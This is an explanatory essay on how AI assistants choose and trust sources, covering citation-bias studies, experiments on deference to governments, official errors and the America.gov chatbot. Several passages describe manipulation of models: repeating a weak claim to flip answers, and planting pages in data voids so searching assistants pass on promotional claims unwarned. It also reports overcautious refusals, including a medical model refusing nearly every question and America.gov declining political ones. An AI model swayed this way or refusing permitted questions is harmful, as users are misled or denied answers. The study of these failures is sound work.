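The website that supplied the votes also recorded the sources behind each answer. Yang counted 366,087 citations that 12 models made between March and May 2025. Of these, 9% linked to news outlets, slightly fewer than linked to social media. The table describes the news citations.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters (22.8%) | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
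| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, among those with ratings | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist. The gap between left and right persisted after Yang controlled for the question's topic and wording and the user's country. A conservative could reasonably object to an assistant that cites almost no right-leaning outlets.

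The apparent size of the imbalance depends on who labels the outlets. Yang's labels are based on voter records and show which party's supporters shared an outlet's links on Twitter. On this measure, The New York Times, CNN and the Guardian count as centrist, which many conservatives would dispute. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) quotes an earlier study that used ratings from the websites AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check to class The New York Times as left-leaning. The paper criticizes researchers for rarely discussing how Media Bias/Fact Check arrives at its ratings, which require a lot of interpretation.

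Yang's quality scores draw partly on the same website and partly on ratings by fact-checkers and academics, so someone who distrusts fact-checkers will not find the 96% figure reassuring. The scores also apply to whole outlets, so they can't show whether a particular article was right. The New York Times would presumably have scored well in 2002, when it was printing defectors' false claims about Iraqi weapons.

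There is also no agreed share of citations that right-leaning outlets should receive. An even split would be fair only if both sides published about the same amount of accurate reporting on the questions people ask, and Yang did not measure that. Earlier audits found a similar tilt in Google's ordinary search results, so some of the tilt in assistants' citations may come from search.

More recent results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on which company made the chatbot. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. All four routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, which matters most where those outlets carry propaganda. Forum AI judged that 90% of the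 answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure depends heavily on Forum AI's standards for bias and sourcing, because only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error.

### Claude's health citations

News outlets are rarely cited in answers to health questions. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations*, put 3,172 common health questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026 and analysed 10,038 of its citations. Of these, 97.8% went to established institutions, a category that included hospitals, government bodies, professional associations, reference works, journals and the press. Government bodies received 31.6% of all citations. The other 2.2% went to commercial health websites.

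The Mayo Clinic received 24.7% of all citations, and ten organisations received 57.8%. These are mostly sensible sources for medical questions, but an error on the Mayo Clinic's website could reach a very large number of people through Claude.

Claude cited peer-reviewed journals only 40 times, or 0.4%. It sent people to institutions' summaries of research and almost never to the research itself. Most patients will find a summary easier to use, but a dissenting expert's evidence usually appears in a journal well before institutions accept it, as Barry Marshall's did. An assistant that rarely cites journals might miss such evidence for years.

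In a sample of the cited pages, Jacques and colleagues found that 86% of commercial pages carried a statement that a medical professional had reviewed them, compared with 14% of government pages. They suggest that institutions are cited for their name and authority alone, while commercial sites need visible credentials, but they caution that their data can't establish the cause. Search engines may favour well-known institutions before Claude chooses among the results.

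They did not check whether the pages were accurate or supported Claude's answers. Some users could not have checked either, because 296 of the 838 sampled links, or 35%, had moved or did not work. The share across all of Claude's citations may differ, because the sample deliberately included more of the rarer source types.

How often a chatbot names health agencies can change within months. *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, by Washington and Yilma, describes a small test for KFF in which Yilma asked three chatbots about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. At first, ChatGPT named agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Food and Drug Administration only when the claim concerned COVID-19 or vaccines, but by 2024 it was naming institutions on a wider range of health topics. Google's chatbot at first named institutions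 for most questions, but later gave only general links, and only for some questions. Microsoft's Copilot cited public health organisations throughout. One person's test can't establish a general trend, but it shows that a user who switched between these products, or waited a few months, could have received a different impression of how much weight to give the agencies' statements.

### A test with invented sources

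Claude may cite a government page because the model favours government sources or because the search engine ranked that page first. To separate these explanations, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed the search step in *Whose Facts Win?* and invented everything that a model might already be biased for or against.

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities, and changed one fact at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting accounts. For example, two tables about a fictional woman might differ only in her birth year, which is 1974 in one and 1979 in the other. The model saw both tables and had to choose an answer. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user with a handle such as @GrantedMortal7505.

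They measured the model's preference between two sources as the change in an answer's probability once the sources are named:

preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives 1974 a probability of 50% without sources. If this rises to 65% when a civil registry supports 1974 and a social media user supports 1979, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. In terms of Bayes' rule, naming the sources multiplied the odds of 1974 by about 1.9. Subtracting the original 50% removes any existing bias towards 1974. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the list, and averaged the results over all the pairs.

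Across the 13 open-weight models tested, which anyone can download and run, the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users below both. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a claim with any named source to one labelled as having no source.

All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A large readership is weak evidence that a newspaper has one woman's birth year right, though it may give the paper more to lose from a mistake. Academic titles, which might seem more relevant, made only a small difference.

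Nothing in the tables showed which account was right, so a cautious model could have declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%. Some larger models used it far more often, but it remained a minority choice for most models. The order of preference among sources stayed the same in 11 models.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to learn how it behaves. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the choices the models had made between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the choices but was stronger. In 38, about one in five, it pointed significantly the other way. A user who distrusts institutions therefore shouldn't rely on an assistant's own account of whether it favours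 the government.

The ranking may be reasonable for birth dates, since a civil registry probably keeps better records than a stranger online. But the facts were invented, so there was no way to check whether the ranking made the models more accurate. The invented agencies also had no reason to lie. A better test of deference would use two versions of one dispute. In one version, a water agency reports that a private company has contaminated a river, and in the other, the agency denies contaminating the river itself. The agency's word should count for much less in the second version, where it has a motive to lie. A model that had only learned to rank governments first would trust the agency equally in both.

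Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good but deny that any single ranking suits every context. They point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than official sources.

The models tested came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025, and had to answer without reasoning step by step. Leading assistants in late 2026 are far more capable and may weigh sources more carefully. But the preference for some sources over others also extends to real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which Schuster and colleagues cite, found systematic preferences among sources of the same type in news, academic research and online shopping.

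### Repeating a weak source

The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency, the source the models trusted most, against social media users, the source they trusted least, and varied how the users' claim appeared.

| What the model saw against the agency's table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
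| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim in the first two cases, but the models stayed with the government in the third. So they responded almost entirely to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Replacing a duplicate from the same user with a table from a second user added only about four points.

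This is nearly the opposite of how testimony should be combined, because only a second user could add independent evidence. The error could matter a lot in retrieval, where a search often returns many copies of one post or press release. It could favor either side of a dispute, though the researchers did not test a repeated government claim against a single user.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. They kept one copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, unchanged as the "teacher" and trained another as the "student". The training minimised this quantity:

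loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The second term has four times the weight and penalises the student if a repeated table changes its answer.

The researchers trained the student model with newspapers and named people as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. When a government source conflicted with an unattributed claim, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for government. When the government conflicted with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2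 points to 7.2.

Before training, this model preferred the government to a social media user by only 3.4 points. Repetition therefore affected its answers about ten times as much as the difference between the two sources. Models can agree closely on a ranking of sources even if some give it very little weight.

The remedy makes a model more consistent, but it also preserves the teacher's ranking, even if that ranking is bad. If companies apply it widely, models that learn to disregard repeated claims might also disregard two independent sources that agree. The training examples repeated only a single source's table, so the student wasn't trained to distinguish copies from independent corroboration.

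### Fabricated medical advice

Neither answer in the birth-year test was true. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in early 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues used claims that doctors knew to be false. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and short clinical scenarios written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with a bleeding, inflamed gullet to drink cold milk.

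The 20 models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). They accepted 46.1% of the false claims in hospital notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted the fewest, at 10.6% overall, while some others accepted more than 60%.

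The models accepted false claims five times as often in hospital notes as in Reddit posts. Format may explain part of that gap, but the study does not establish how much. Live Science describes the claims as exactly the same in both formats, but in Mount Sinai's account the hospital notes contained recommendations that a doctor had just invented, while the Reddit posts contained well-known myths. The training data probably included many rebuttals of the myths and none of the invented advice. The models also accepted relatively few of the false claims in the doctors' scenarios, although those were clinical too.

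Another part of the study isolates the effect of authority better, because the researchers gave the models the same claims with and without an endorsement. One endorsement said that a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed the statement. Medical Brief reports that this appeal to authority raised acceptance by less than three points, to 34.6%.

Saying that many people supported a claim had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, cutting acceptance by almost 20 points. Schuster and colleagues' models, by contrast, were easily swayed when the same text appeared twice. The studies used different models and tasks, but a model may well identify an appeal to popularity as a bad argument and still be swayed by repetition, because repetition contains no argument to identify.

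Omar and colleagues tested only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Dennstädt mentions a medical model, MediPhi, that accepted none of them because it refused to answer almost every question. Distrusting Reddit is useful only if a model still accepts true claims posted there, such as a patient's accurate report of a side effect that doctors have not yet recognised. To measure that, researchers would need to present both true and false claims in each format and compare how often a model accepts each.

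Fake research can also mislead assistants outside the laboratory. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put fake studies of it online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reports that the papers named a nonexistent university and said they were made up, yet within weeks chatbots were telling users about the condition as if it were real. Nicholas Tiller, who tested five chatbots on health questions in 2025, told the newspaper that they mostly do not weigh information by the reliability of its source. That is too strong for models in general, since the name attached to a claim clearly changed the answers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. But a name or a format is easy to fake, and the chatbots that repeated the bixonimania papers had evidently not checked whether the university existed.

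## When the official source is wrong

The models that preferred an invented government agency to every other kind of source had learned a preference that usually leads to correct answers. But when an agency is wrong, an assistant with this preference repeats the error to everyone who asks, and may also make it harder to correct.

### How an error hardens

Suppose 80 web pages repeat an agency's statement and 20 dispute it. An assistant that sides with the agency repeats the statement to its users, some of whom put the answer into blog posts, essays and news articles. If they publish 100 such pages a year, the agency's share of the pages rises from 80% to 90% after one year and 93% after two. Nobody has retested the statement, so the new pages add no evidence. But a search will find them, and developers may train the next model on them.

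If the agency then changes its mind, its one new page competes with 280 old ones. An assistant that answers without searching could easily miss the change. A correction can be missed in the same way if assistants start repeating a false claim against an agency.

Nobody seems to have measured this whole process for a real official error. The closest evidence is The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of bixonimania, an invented eye condition. If chatbots repeated openly fake studies, they would presumably repeat a real agency's mistake that thousands of reputable sites had copied. This supports the first step, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbots' answers then produce more support for the claim.

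Most of the errors below predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a deferential assistant's answers are hypothetical. It would have repeated the official position at the time.

### The WHO on airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which are too heavy to hang in the air. If that was right, people could protect themselves by keeping a metre apart and washing their hands. If the virus also floated in much smaller particles, called aerosols, it could build up in a closed room, and opening a window would matter a great deal.

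Some evidence for aerosol spread was already public. On 17 March, researchers had reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the virus stayed infectious in laboratory aerosols for at least three hours. The day after the WHO's post, the Los Angeles Times described a choir rehearsal in Washington State where about 60 people had sung together, avoiding handshakes and using hand sanitiser. Health investigators later counted 53 confirmed or probable cases among the 61 people present.

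The WHO's evidence was weaker than it sounded. A brief from the same week cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China, in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. But investigators who trace a patient's close contacts will mostly find infections among close contacts, whether or not the virus can also travel across a room. Physicists and engineers who study airborne particles were best placed to judge. One of them, Lidia Morawska, led a group of 36 scientists who appealed to the WHO within days.

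An assistant that deferred to the WHO would have told a choir director on 30 March 2020 that the virus was not airborne. After the WHO conceded on 9 July that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, the assistant would have called such spread possible. The WHO did not plainly use the word "airborne" on its main public information page until December 2021. Its former chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in 2022 that it should have used the word much earlier.

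In March 2020, an assistant that weighed the evidence could have said that the WHO denied airborne spread, that a laboratory study and a choir outbreak suggested otherwise, and that singing indoors was a bad idea until more was known. Airborne spread was not yet proven, but postponing a rehearsal does so little harm that even a modest probability would have justified the advice.

### The laboratory-origin dispute

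The early official answer on the origin of COVID-19 was overconfident, but nobody has shown that it was wrong. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and The Lancet published a fuller account of his interests only in June 2021. In March 2020, five virologists wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not think any laboratory scenario was plausible. Their lead author, Kristian Andersen, had in early February privately called a laboratory escape very likely. Andersen and his colleagues say that new data changed their minds, including the discovery of related viruses in pangolins. That may well be true, but readers did not learn how recently the virologists had held the opposite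 view until their private messages came out in 2023.

Neither group spoke for a government, but officials and journalists relied on both. In February 2021 a team convened by the WHO visited Wuhan and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Seven weeks later the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough and that every hypothesis remained open. An assistant that deferred to the WHO would have changed its answer in those seven weeks, although nobody had learned anything important about the laboratory. Similarly, in February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped.

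The best evidence was in China, in the laboratory's records and the files of the earliest patients. The Chinese government has not released enough of it to settle the question. Without those records, nobody outside China had grounds to dismiss the idea of a laboratory accident as a conspiracy theory.

The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, and swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from the virus and from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related viruses, is in the same city. The CIA said in January 2025 that it favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 website with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true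 origin. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident without data that China had withheld.

An assistant that defers to official sources will therefore give an American user one answer if it follows the White House and nearly the opposite if it follows the WHO. An assistant should say that both origins are possible, that most of the published scientific evidence favours the market, and that the missing records could change this.

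### The Post Office prosecutions

Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office, a state-owned company, prosecuted about 700 people who ran or worked in local branches. Its evidence was usually that Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded more money than the branch had in its till. Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Branch managers had little chance of producing such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

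| Date | Evidence, and who had it | A deferential answer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | A Fujitsu support specialist wrote internally that one fault had existed for years | Horizon is reliable |
| May 2009 | Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven managers who blamed Horizon | The Post Office says Horizon is robust, and courts have agreed |
| October 2010 | Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that affected dozens of branches | The same, with another conviction to cite |
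| July 2013 | Independent investigators reported that bugs had affected 76 branches | There were isolated faults but no systemic problem |
| December 2019 | The High Court ruled that earlier versions of Horizon had not been remotely robust | Horizon was unreliable |

Most of the hundreds of convictions depended on the same software and on the same company's assurance that it worked. An assistant that treated each conviction as new evidence would have counted the same evidence repeatedly. Many managers who phoned the Post Office's helpline were told that nobody else had reported such problems, which kept them from discovering how many similar complaints there were.

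How an assistant should have treated Computer Weekly's 2009 article is less obvious. A manager who had stolen money would also have blamed the computer, and among more than 11,000 branches, a reporter could probably have found seven people to complain about a system that worked perfectly. But investigators often failed to trace the supposedly stolen money, which is more likely if it never existed. A careful assistant would have called the matter unresolved and advised an accused manager to demand the error logs. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more data before her trial in October 2010 but didn't get what they wanted. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

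### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) dropped a position that the evidence supported, whereas the WHO and the Post Office had held on to theirs for too long. The CDC's website had told parents that studies found no link between vaccines and autism. The new text called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link. *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), an article in the strongly partisan National Memo, reported that the change stunned the agency's scientists. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change.

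The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top with an asterisk, so an assistant could quote the same official page for either answer. The CDC explained in a note that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor who chaired the Senate's health committee. Cassidy responded that vaccines "will not cause autism", according to Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts*. Leading autism groups also condemned the new text.

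No study can completely rule out a link, because every estimate has a margin of error. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found 7% less autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, with a margin of error from 15% less to 2% more. So the data are compatible with a very small increase, but not with a vaccine that causes a substantial share of autism. The CDC had a better point about other infant vaccines. Researchers have studied them less than MMR, so it is fair to say there is less evidence about them, but that doesn't suggest they cause harm.

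The agency's name and web address stayed the same, but its statement became much weaker evidence. If a minister who has long blamed vaccines can order the text, the CDC would publish it whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. KFF Health News, KFF's newsroom, also reports political pressure. Former staff told it about plans for a campaign that put more emphasis on vaccine risks, which a department official called "categorically false". KFF's *Rare or Unverified Outcomes Shape Vaccine Safety and Gender Care Debates* (2026) gives another example, in which a federal memo about alleged deaths from COVID-19 vaccines made a story more credible than the evidence warranted.

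A vaccine sceptic could reply that the CDC promoted vaccination, so it would also have published the *old* page whether or not it was true. That suspicion is reasonable, and it would be a serious problem if the CDC had been the only source. But the Danish researchers did not work for the CDC, and Denmark's health service has little to gain from protecting an American agency. An assistant can discount what the CDC said both before and after November 2025 and still conclude that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism.

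### How assistants answered afterwards

In February 2025, before the change, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested five chatbots. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. About half of all the answers were problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. At that time official sources, medical bodies and journals all agreed about vaccines, so a chatbot could answer well by repeating any of them.

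In October 2026, after the agreement had broken down, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes the test as informal. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. It still cited the CDC for the two-dose schedule. Either it relied on the agency for the schedule but not for the autism question, which would be good judgment, or its training text contained so many older statements that the new page made little difference. The test cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is, the hardening process happened to protect a true claim this time and might also protect a false one.

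The centre also asked ChatGPT for help with avoiding vaccination. When it requested key papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT said it would separate real side effects from findings that other scientists had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then listed no papers. Such papers exist, because the MMR vaccine does have rare side effects, such as seizures caused by fever. A parent who already suspects a cover-up would probably take the missing list as confirmation. When the centre asked what to tell a doctor in support of refusing the vaccine, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on specific worries. It did find a paediatric practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, and pointed out that accepting them is different from signing an exemption.

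This evidence comes from one product and a small set of questions. A better experiment would ask several models the same question, once with the CDC's old page in their search results and once with its new page, and measure how much the answers change.

### Rival vaccine guidance

Many doctors stopped deferring to the CDC at about the same time. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, Karen Brown (2026) interviewed John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts who had relied on the agency for 30 years and used to send worried parents to its website. Snyder came to regard the CDC as "a completely unreputable source of information" after Kennedy dismissed every member of its vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements who included prominent vaccine sceptics. Some paediatricians now write their own material for families.

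Larger bodies have done the same. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, although the CDC no longer did. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states began coordinating its own.

These states are also official sources, so "follow the government" no longer gives a single answer about childhood vaccines. Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. This is good advice for most conditions, but on vaccines and autism it treats both the CDC's new text and the studies that contradict it as trusted, so the chatbot still has to choose between them. An assistant that gives both the state and federal recommendations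 and explains why they diverged would at least let a parent in Oregon know that the two governments disagree.

### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov, the US government's AI assistant, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 such sources and uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

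The AI assistant on America.gov contradicted the president on its first morning. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the assistant told the Associated Press that official sources do not show fraud changing the outcome of the 2020 election. It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming is largely due to human emissions. It used the name Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an executive order to rebrand the department as the Department of War. An executive order is also an official source, so even this assistant had to rank one official source above another.

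Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tested the chatbot on more of the president's claims. Trump had said that grocery prices had come way down, but the chatbot cited Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing that they had not. Trump had also said that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under President Biden. The chatbot gave a figure of 139 for 2023, which counts only bankruptcies under the chapter of bankruptcy law meant for farmers. Farmers can also use other chapters, so the actual total is higher, but it would have to be enormously higher for the claim to be true.

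The site then began declining "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) dates this to the following day, but Weissert saw it begin while Trump was still speaking at the launch. By Tuesday afternoon the site would not answer Legum's question about grocery prices, but by the evening it was answering such questions again. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on Wednesday morning the site refused to answer Lotz's questions about the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace, though it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon.

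During the refusals, the chatbot still cited official inflation data. When it was asked on Wednesday whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, it replied that the consumer price index did not support that claim.

The White House did not tell reporters whether it had ordered the refusals, only that the site would continue to be updated. David Nesting, a former government technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A model may classify election questions as borderline political, so that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also classify these questions differently, and the site may reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a foundation for evaluating AI, thought chance was a possible explanation, but that the site's restrictions could also be steering answers towards what the president wants.

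Chance alone does not explain the timing very well. Several reporters got answers on Tuesday morning and refusals soon afterwards, on a subject that had just embarrassed the president. A changed instruction would explain that, and a partial reversal could explain the mixed results on Wednesday. But to be confident, someone would have needed to ask the same question hundreds of times at regular intervals, and nobody did. The government could settle the matter by publishing the system prompt and its history, as xAI did after Grok's failures in 2025.

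In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the doctor and epidemiologist Céline Gounder asked the site 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. Gounder found that it got some right and some wrong, and points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) reports that the paediatrician Paul Offit found false and biased information about vaccines on the site. Yet when Legum asked about Trump's claim that the country required "72 jabs" for children, the chatbot correctly replied that it did not.

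The rule of using only official sources worked when the records came from statisticians or had been settled years earlier, but it was bound to work badly when the official in charge had rewritten the records.

### Kennedy's argument for AI

On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit of the Make America Healthy Again movement that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their own medical advice. He added that public officials would never again be able to dominate people by telling them to trust the experts (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). In one of his examples, which Gounder quotes, an official says that a vaccine will prevent infection and transmission, and AI might reply that it does not.

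In March 2021 Rochelle Walensky, then head of the CDC, overstated the protection vaccines gave when she said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus. The agency qualified her statement within days, and that July an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, infected hundreds of vaccinated people. A good assistant would have said that the vaccines lowered the risk of infection for a time and lowered the risk of death by much more.

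The cancer specialist Ezekiel Emanuel told Perrone that Kennedy does not understand how AI works. In Emanuel's view, AI aggregates the medical literature, so a patient who consults it is still getting medical expertise. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department replied that this was only one narrow use, and the aim was to help people compare their own data with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors.

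Aggregating the literature can help a patient catch an official's mistake, even though Emanuel is right about where the models' knowledge comes from. In April 2020, a model with access to scientists' research on aerosols could have used it to contradict the WHO. Kennedy's argument holds only if the assistant is free to contradict whoever is in office, including him. ChatGPT did this when it told the Pennsylvania testers that the measles vaccine does not cause autism.

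### The case for deferring anyway

Agencies make thousands of routine statements about drug doses, floods and tax deadlines, and nearly all of them are right. Most people who challenge an agency on a technical question are wrong. Nobody has complete counts, but the gap in accuracy is surely large, so independent judgment is riskier than the famous official errors suggest.

Suppose agencies and their challengers disagree on 1,000 questions, and the agencies are wrong on 20. An assistant that always defers to the agencies makes 20 errors. Suppose another assistant judges each case for itself, catching 14 of the 20 official errors but wrongly rejecting 5% of the 980 correct statements. It misses 6 errors and adds 49 of its own, for a total of 55. To make fewer errors than the first assistant, it would have to wrongly reject fewer than 14 of the 980 correct statements, or about 1.4%.

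Independent judgment does better than deference if missing an official error is harmful enough. If missing one is five times as bad as wrongly contradicting an agency, deference causes 100 units of harm and independent judgment causes 79. Missing an error could easily be that much worse if the error becomes entrenched or sends innocent people to prison. But wrongly telling parents to refuse a measles vaccine could be just as harmful, which would favor deference again.

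Agencies also find many of their own mistakes. *RFK Jr.’s Next Move* (Offit, 2026) lists vaccine harms that researchers confirmed, from a rare paralysis after the 1976 swine flu vaccine to heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. Offit co-invented a rotavirus vaccine and is one of Kennedy's main critics, but these findings are public and some hurt manufacturers badly. In April 2021, US agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder in almost seven million doses. A system that can detect harms that rare would very probably have detected it if vaccines caused a large share of autism, so the agencies' earlier denial of a link deserved a lot of weight.

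The same reasoning applies to Kennedy's new safety programme, announced on 8 October 2026. It will pay doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries, and it may uncover real injuries. But the number of reports will rise even if the vaccines are no more harmful than before, so an assistant should not treat a higher count as evidence of greater danger.

America.gov gave another reason to defer to official sources, because the records that contradicted the president were themselves official. Statistical agencies publish on fixed schedules, using methods they chose before anyone knew the results, which makes their figures awkward for whichever party is in power. But this protection is limited. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and if staff come to fear for their jobs, their figures will become less reliable.

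An assistant could defer to an agency by default and become suspicious only when the agency has reversed itself without new data, its leaders have a stake in the answer, or comparable bodies abroad disagree. It would then rarely reject a correct official claim. This rule would have caught the CDC's autism page, because the CDC had reversed itself without new data and comparable bodies abroad disagreed. It would also have caught the Post Office, which had its own reputation to protect. But it would have missed the WHO's mistake about airborne spread. In March 2020 the WHO had not reversed itself and had no obvious stake in the answer, and most national health agencies agreed with it. To catch that error, an assistant would have had to examine the evidence from the choir outbreak.

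## When distrust of institutions lets false claims in

An assistant that looks beyond official sources can catch their errors, but it will also come across claims from people who are lying, selling something or working for a foreign government. Whether it repeats those claims depends a good deal on what else it can find on the subject.

### Subjects that only promoters write about

A data void is a topic on which a search finds little or no reliable information. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine a parent asking an assistant whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The seller made up the name, so every page about Ulvexa comes from the seller. A parent looking through a list of search results might at least notice that no hospital or newspaper mentions it, but an assistant's answer hides this.

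The researchers created 56 voids, published a single page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of answers overall, and in 42.3% when it was on an established site or on a new site the researchers had registered with search engines. Only 26.8% of the answers that drew on a page's content warned the user about it, so in roughly a fifth of all answers the assistant used the page without a warning.

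Distrust of institutions makes this trick easier. The promoter tells people not to believe the newspapers and to look up a particular phrase themselves. Guerra and colleagues cite research on American church groups whose members were told to search for details of a tax bill instead of trusting mainstream coverage. People who search this way think they are doing independent research, although someone else chose the search terms. Breaking news also creates voids. After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible appeared online before any official information did.

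The seller would call Ulvexa safe whether or not it was, so the page is not evidence either way. An assistant should tell the parent that it found only promotional material. The assistant should not treat the lack of warnings as a good sign, because probably nobody else has tested the product.

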